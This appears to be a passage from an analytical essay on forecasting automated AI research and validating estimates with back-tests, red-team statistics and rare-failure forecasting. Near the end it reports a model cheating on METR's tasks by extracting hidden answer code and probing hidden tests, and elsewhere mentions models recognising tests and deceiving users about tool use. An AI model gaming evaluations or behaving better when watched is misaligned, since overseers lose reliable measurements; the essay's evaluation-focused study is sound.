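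None of these figures measures $r$. The formula describes a lab where AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, but in these companies people still direct the work and the stock of chips keeps growing. Progress can speed up just because AI is taking over more of the work, even if $r$ is 0.5, and this speedup ends once AI does all of it. So Anthropic's doubling is good evidence that AI now helps a great deal, but weak evidence about whether the loop would sustain itself.

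METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, compute and data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no significant ones. It had little confidence in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

The best-known forecast built on this kind of feedback is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI automates all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. One of the models behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave a large weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

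The blogger titotal criticised the shape of this curve in June 2025. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. The date depends on the 10% reduction in doubling time, which was a judgement, and hardly at all on the starting point, which is the part METR had measured. The 10% is also close to what an $r$ of 1.2 gives for software efficiency, so the curve more or less assumes that the quantity it tracks is above the threshold.

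The forecasters had two reasons to expect a curve of this kind. People can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them would have an unlimited horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. The forecasters also thought that going from month-long to year-long tasks might take fewer new skills than going from hour-long to day-long ones. These are decent arguments that the curve must eventually bend upwards, but they don't show that it has started to, or how sharply it bends. The group accepted some of titotal's criticisms and later replaced the model.

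In early 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. Progress on their quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and most of their qualitative predictions were on track. Averaging the quantitative predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the forecasters preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen were about compute. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for the slowdown they expected in compute and staff growth moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

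The forecasters then moved their dates earlier. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all of those involved thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a large deliberate slowdown. Before that, even the one who expected it soonest had given only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. That is a better reason to change a forecast than the conversations that moved most of Cotra's dates in 2022. But the other two companies with published figures have much smaller speed-ups, and data from another company could reverse a shift of a year or more that was based on one company's data.

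### Do real tasks fall below the curve?

Ramez Naam thinks the forecasters are extrapolating the wrong thing. His figures for real work at OpenAI and Google fell far below the benchmark curves, and in *The Real World vs the Graphs* he finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of the real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

Naam himself says that a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, real work would reach the same point as the curve a little over two years later. His more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the curves predicted.

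OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. Under Ord's assumption of a constant failure rate, the rise from 23% to 46% on the shorter tasks means that the horizon became about 1.9 times as long in seven months. The longer tasks give the same result. Hamilton's curve, with its exponent at 0.6, gives about threefold growth. Naam quotes a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 16.4 points a year, OpenAI's models should have gained nearly ten points in those seven months, which would make their horizon 3.8 times as long. Performance on real tasks therefore did improve more slowly than the index implies, but the difference over the period was a factor of between 1.3 and 2, much smaller than the gap in levels.

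OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the agents improved. If they chose harder ones, the success rates understate the progress. Naam also acknowledges that METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters expected some gap between benchmark times and real ones.

An unreliable agent can also save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent gets it right 46% of the time, and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the researcher always lets the agent try first, the average falls to just under 1.9 hours, which is 1.6 times as fast. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is slightly over three hours, so the agent slows the researcher down. Slow checking is common enough to matter. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain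 mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Horizons at 80% success are therefore a poor guide to the speed-up unless someone also measures checking time.

Naam also questions how much of Anthropic's acceleration AI caused. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is only one of those inputs, so AI's contribution remains unclear.

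### A limit on the rate of progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July 2026 models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the full assessment and thought the models had probably crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration itself. Even after eleven weeks inside the company, experts could still dispute whether the threshold had been crossed, so it is a poor warning.

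Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that needs neither $r$ nor a harm estimate. They calculated expected harm for hacking but not here, because automated research has no single route to harm and could worsen several other risks, including loss of control over AI. Instead, they would quantify AI progress, establish the past trend in its rate, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They believe such a minimum already covers the wording of all three leading companies' policies.

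It has the great advantage of using things that people can observe. It still needs a baseline, and Anthropic's case shows how much the result depends on which one is chosen. If the floor were a doubling of the past rate, Anthropic's 1.9 would fall just short, with a range that extends well to either side, and the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models would be clearly below. The result could also depend on whether a company's unreleased models count. Infobae reports that the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure for Anthropic was higher because it included newer, still-internal models.

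Noise in the scores would also delay detection of a speed-up. The uncertainty range for one model on Epoch AI's public index can be about seven points wide. If the frontier went from gaining 14 points a year to gaining 28, it would be three and a half points above the old trend after three months and seven after six months. Regulators would therefore need about half a year to be confident that the pace had doubled. If AI had taken over all the research at the start of those six months, with an $r$ of 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the software would be about 1,000 times as efficient by the end.

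## How can a theoretical estimate be checked against data?

Analysts can wait half a year for enough index scores to show whether a calculation was wrong, but some checks are faster. Even an estimate of something that has never happened depends on claims about observable things, and analysts can test those claims separately, though every test leaves something out.

### Testing the method and its inputs

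The easiest check is a back-test, which applies the method using only what people knew at some past date and compares its answer with what followed. Pachocki's use of prediction loss does badly on an informal version of this test, since by his own account it was not clear beforehand which abilities each drop in loss would bring.

OpenAI has back-tested a way of predicting how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then counts the bad replies, such as those that deceive the user about a tool. Across several GPT-5 releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour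 whose real frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual test prompts, chosen because earlier models handled them badly, cover only some of these kinds of misbehaviour. For the kinds they cover, the test prompts got the direction right 54% of the time and the simulation 92%.

Hindsight can bias back-tests, because someone who knows the outcome can discard the versions of a method that got it wrong, perhaps without noticing. Past cases may also resemble one another more than they resemble the next case. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

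Replacing assumed inputs with measured ones, one at a time, shows where an error came from. For example, using a measured rate of algorithmic progress was enough to move Cotra's date from 2050 to 2036. Williams and colleagues similarly tested their largest error. They had predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. The difference between the simulated and real environments contributed much more to this error than the use of older conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own. With a perfect environment, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

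A more accurate input can make the final estimate worse. Suppose an estimate multiplies two numbers, one three times too high and the other three times too low. The errors cancel, so the product is correct. Replacing the number that was too high with an accurate measurement makes the product three times too low, even though one input has improved. An analyst who keeps only the replacements that move the answer in a plausible direction will therefore keep some errors and discard some corrections.

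Sensitivity analysis helps an analyst decide which input to measure next. In the simple version, the analyst changes one input and observes the result. A better version gives every input a range, because a small change to a well-known input matters less than a large change to a poorly known one. Suppose a harm estimate multiplies the number of attacks (uncertain by a factor of 1.5), the success rate (a factor of 3) and the damage per attack (a factor of 10), where each factor is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. Each input's share of the total uncertainty is then proportional to the squared logarithm of its factor.

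| Input | Uncertain by a factor of | Share of the uncertainty | 90% range of the result if this input were known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 1.5 | 2% | Factor of 66 each way |
| Success rate | 3 | 18% | Factor of 47 each way |
| Damage per attack | 10 | 79% | Factor of 7 each way |

When all three quantities are uncertain, the range is a factor of 70 in either direction, so even a perfect count of attacks would help very little. Attacks are probably the easiest of the three to measure, which is a good reason to do this calculation before collecting any data.

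Sensitivity analysis covers only the choices that analysts think to vary. In March, METR (2026) examined how its statistical assumptions affect its time horizon estimates. Capping task lengths at eight hours, for instance, lowered the 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. METR judged that more complex statistical models were fairly unlikely to push the results outside their stated ranges. Three months later, a decision about how to score cheating pushed results outside those ranges.

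Deriving an estimate a second way can expose a mistake in its structure, as long as the two derivations share few assumptions. The cosmic-ray evidence was valuable in the collider debate because it did not require physicists to settle how strange quarks behave. The amount of disagreement to expect depends on how uncertain each estimate is. If two estimates are each uncertain by half an order of magnitude, their difference is uncertain by $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of five. The sevenfold gap between the two estimates of Mythos Preview's success against a company network, 8.4% and 60%, is therefore unremarkable if they are that uncertain. If each were supposed to be accurate within 20%, at least one would have to be badly wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, since measurements of the speed of light in the late 1930s agreed with one another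 and were all too low.

### Weighing theory against a measurement

When a calculation and a measurement of the same quantity disagree, the usual method is to average them, giving each a weight proportional to one over the square of its uncertainty. Errors in these estimates tend to be multiplicative, so the averaging is done on logarithms. If a calculation is uncertain by $\sigma_T$ orders of magnitude and a measurement by $\sigma_M$, the calculation's weight is

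$$w_T = \frac{1/\sigma_T^2}{1/\sigma_T^2 + 1/\sigma_M^2}$$

If the calculation is uncertain by two orders of magnitude and the measurement by half of one, the calculation gets a weight of 0.25 / (0.25 + 4), or about 6%, and the measurement gets the other 94%. The table shows how the combined estimate changes as the measurement becomes less certain, for a calculated failure rate of one in a million and a measured rate of one in 1,000.

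| Measurement uncertain by (orders of magnitude) | Weight on the calculation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 3 | 69% | 1 in 120,000 |

A mediocre measurement should usually get more weight than a typical theory-derived estimate, and the theory should substantially affect the result only when the data are nearly as uncertain. People tend to understate their margins of error, but widening both margins by the same factor leaves the weights unchanged. Overconfidence distorts the weights only if the analyst has been more overconfident about one estimate than the other.

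The formula assumes that both numbers describe the same thing and that their errors are unbiased and independent. It also produces an average when the numbers are too far apart for one to be meaningful. If the calculation had given one in a trillion, the two numbers would be nine orders of magnitude apart, more than four times their combined uncertainty. The analyst should then look for the mistake instead of averaging them.

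### What a clean record can show

For rare failures, the measurement is often a row of zeros. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still gives a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests. If a model has no failures on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, the result shows only that its failure rate on such requests is below 0.57%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester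 would then need 4.7 million trials to show a rate below one in a million. Even at that rate, a model would fail 1,000 times for every billion requests.

The rule requires independent trials, which test sets often don't provide. If the 520 requests were 50 ideas, each reworded about ten times, and the model responded the same way to every version of an idea, the bound would be nearer 6%. The trials must also resemble real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from tests or real users. It classified at least 98.9% of records from each kind of traditional test as tests, against 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 3 million trials without a failure measure only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

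Developers don't always publish enough information to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits near-zero results reported by AI companies, points out that a 0% result without a denominator cannot be turned into a bound. Published denominators also differ in what they count. Anthropic counts challenges that the model could try 30 times each, while in a Gemini report the model had 5 to 30 attempts, depending on difficulty. Zero successes on 20 independent challenges would still be compatible with a true success rate of 14%.

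Clean results can be strong evidence if the attacker is skilled. Suppose a team of testers can break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. Each failed attempt then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Kaur calculates that a passive list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same, if the question were whether a model fails once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000. But a team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence, whatever its success rate. Using this method requires knowing both rates, and measuring them takes examples of safe and unsafe models.

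Testers can also estimate the chance that the next trial will reveal a kind of failure they have not seen before. Under a rule from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 1,000 trials turned up twelve kinds of failure and five of them appeared only once, the chance is about 0.5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid while testing continues, so a developer can stop testing once the bound falls below a chosen limit. Like the rule of three, the bound applies only to the sort of inputs the testers drew.

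### Forecasting failures too rare to see

One way to check a theoretical estimate is to predict a large case from small ones and then run the large case. This worked very well for GPT-4's prediction loss. Researchers have also tried it for rare failures, forecasting them from fewer trials because nobody can run 3 million careful trials for every danger.

A model that usually refuses a harmful question may still answer it once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that the model answers on a given attempt the question's elicitation probability. This probability gives useful information about a question even when the model refuses it in every test.

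Most of the danger comes from the few most effective questions, and the more questions people ask, the more effective the best one is likely to be. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, describes how such maxima grow. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that only one question in $n$ exceeds, the theory predicts a straight line for large $n$:

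$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend the line. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies the logarithm of $p$ by a fixed fraction. Suppose the best question in 100 works one time in 10<sup>6</sup>, and the best in 1,000 works one time in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to 2.67 for the best question in 10,000 and to 1.78 for the best in 100,000, which would work about 1.7% of the time.

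To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the success probability of the most effective question among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. When they used 900 questions to forecast 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72% over all the settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside a factor of ten must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

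They compared this with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest. For the most effective question, the bell curve underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here because they make a model look safe. In forecasts of how often a highly effective question would turn up, the bell curve's average error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000 questions. More data about ordinary questions made the fit more precise but did not correct its wrong assumption about extreme ones.

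The weaknesses are of the kind found in other extrapolations:

- The line depends on ten points. In the example above, if the best question in 100 had worked one time in 10<sup>5</sup> instead of 10<sup>6</sup>, the forecast for the best in 100,000 would drop from 1.7% to 0.3%.
- The forecasts tended to be slightly too high in a test of which model writes better attacks, and the overestimate grew with the distance of the forecast.
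- The questions in the small and large sets came from the same source. Real attackers change their questions when they fail.
- The large sets were at most three orders of magnitude bigger than the small ones, since anything larger would have been too expensive to check.

The last limit matters most because a service that handles a billion requests is six orders of magnitude beyond a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues think the line would continue, and it may, but a forecast that far beyond the test data is again a theory-derived estimate.

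Newer methods try to estimate how often rare events happen without extrapolating. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes an unsafe copy of the model, counts its harmful replies, and corrects for how much more likely the copy was to produce them. If 50 of 500 replies are harmful and the copy was 1,000 times likelier to produce each one, the real model's rate is about one in 10,000. Sampling the real model directly and getting 500 harmless replies could show only that the rate was below 0.6%. The estimate is for one request at a time, so it doesn't show how often people will send such requests.

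Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the frequency of rare behaviour in stages. They generate prompts at random, keep the fraction that cause the worst behaviour, generate more like those, and repeat. If they keep one in ten each time, four rounds reach behaviour that only one in 10,000 random prompts would cause. They used this method to estimate how often models write extremely long replies, sometimes with as few as 200 trials. The estimates varied substantially with the source of the random prompts, so a precise estimate for one source may not hold for another. They warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

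Simulated conversations are closer to real use, but they are less able to detect rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is just under 10%.

### Predictions published in advance

Forecasters who publish a prediction before anyone knows the answer can't adjust their method to fit it. Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses before comparing their GPT-5.4 forecasts with reality, although they had updated their procedure after the model's release. Two held up. The simulation beat OpenAI's usual test prompts, though only narrowly by the usual statistical standard, and no new kind of misbehaviour appeared at a detectable rate. The third, that the simulation would beat a baseline assuming no change from one model to the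 next, did not hold up. The simulation beat the baseline in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed, and among the 11 categories that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation beat the baseline in 8. Forecast checks should include a no-change baseline, because a method can look accurate merely because little happened.

AI Digest, an organisation that explains AI progress, provided a broader test with its survey for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions of the survey's 421 participants, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI.

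| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
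| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though least accurate for hacking. While the survey was running, OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores to 71.7% for software and 24% for mathematics, which helped some participants. The forecasts of revenue and public concern were worse. Revenue was almost twice its median forecast, and public concern was less than a third of its own. Part of the revenue error came from the starting figure, which was several months old. But even with that figure corrected to $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that the more optimistic participants expected would have given only $19.2 billion.

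Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. These three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge forecasters by, and OpenAI's ratings reflect its caution as well as its models' abilities, but these were the questions most relevant to risk thresholds.

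Good benchmark forecasts probably provide very little evidence about the larger theories behind them. In the survey, participants who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Cotra came third, five years after estimating a date for transformative AI from growth rates well below the real ones. Forecasting next year's scores mostly requires knowing the recent trend, and people with very different views of the next 20 years can do that equally well.

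### When the measurement is unstable

All of these checks treat the data as the firmer side of the comparison. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another it slipped code into its trial submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR (2026) reports the 50% horizon under each way of handling these attempts:

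| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

None of these treatments measures whether the model could have done the task honestly. An estimate of what it could do honestly would fall roughly between the result from counting every cheat as a failure, which assumes the model never could have, and the result from counting every cheat as a success, which assumes it always could have. Leaving the cheats out removed all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. The usual rule's range reaches only 40 hours, while changing the rule gives 270. METR said it considered none of the numbers robust.

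Cheating worsened an existing problem, which is that METR has too few tasks hard enough to find the limits of the strongest models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks are expensive to time. Paying one programmer to do a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming someone agreed to do it. METR also corrected an error in its statistical procedure in March 2026 that had affected its measurements. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer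 tasks and lists METR's robustness checks alongside the results, but still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure.

Such a measurement can rule out only theories that are inconsistent with all of its readings. A forecast of two hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would be hard to defend, since even the lowest reading's range starts at five hours. But the measurement can't rule out forecasts of 15 hours or 150 hours, which have very different consequences for safety.

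The trend can narrow this down. Lee gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about three hours. If horizons double every six or seven months, a model tested ten and a half months later should reach about 9 hours. If they double every four months, the pace that Newsroom America reports for METR's original chart, it should reach about 19. A reasonable forecast is then 13 hours, uncertain by a factor of two. Under the weighting formula, combining this forecast with the 11.3-hour reading gives about 12 hours, and combining it with the 71-hour reading gives about 16, although the two readings differ by a factor of six.

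That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The 71-hour measurement is so uncertain that it gets a weight of only 14%, so the combined figure mostly repeats the forecast. The measurement and the trend are also not independent, because the trend comes from METR's earlier measurements under the rule that counts cheating as failure. If a model had jumped far ahead, this procedure would pull the estimate back toward the trend and hide the jump. Regulators watching for a break in the trend would then discount the evidence of one.

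METR relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Even that comparison depends on the scoring rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. Other benchmarks are an imperfect check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of its employees, not even the two that top its capabilities index.

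METR did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it had reached "Critical", the highest level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further and states that the model is below "High", the level beneath Critical. The same shaky evidence supports METR's claim much better than OpenAI's, because a rough measurement is enough to rule out Critical if the model is far below that level.
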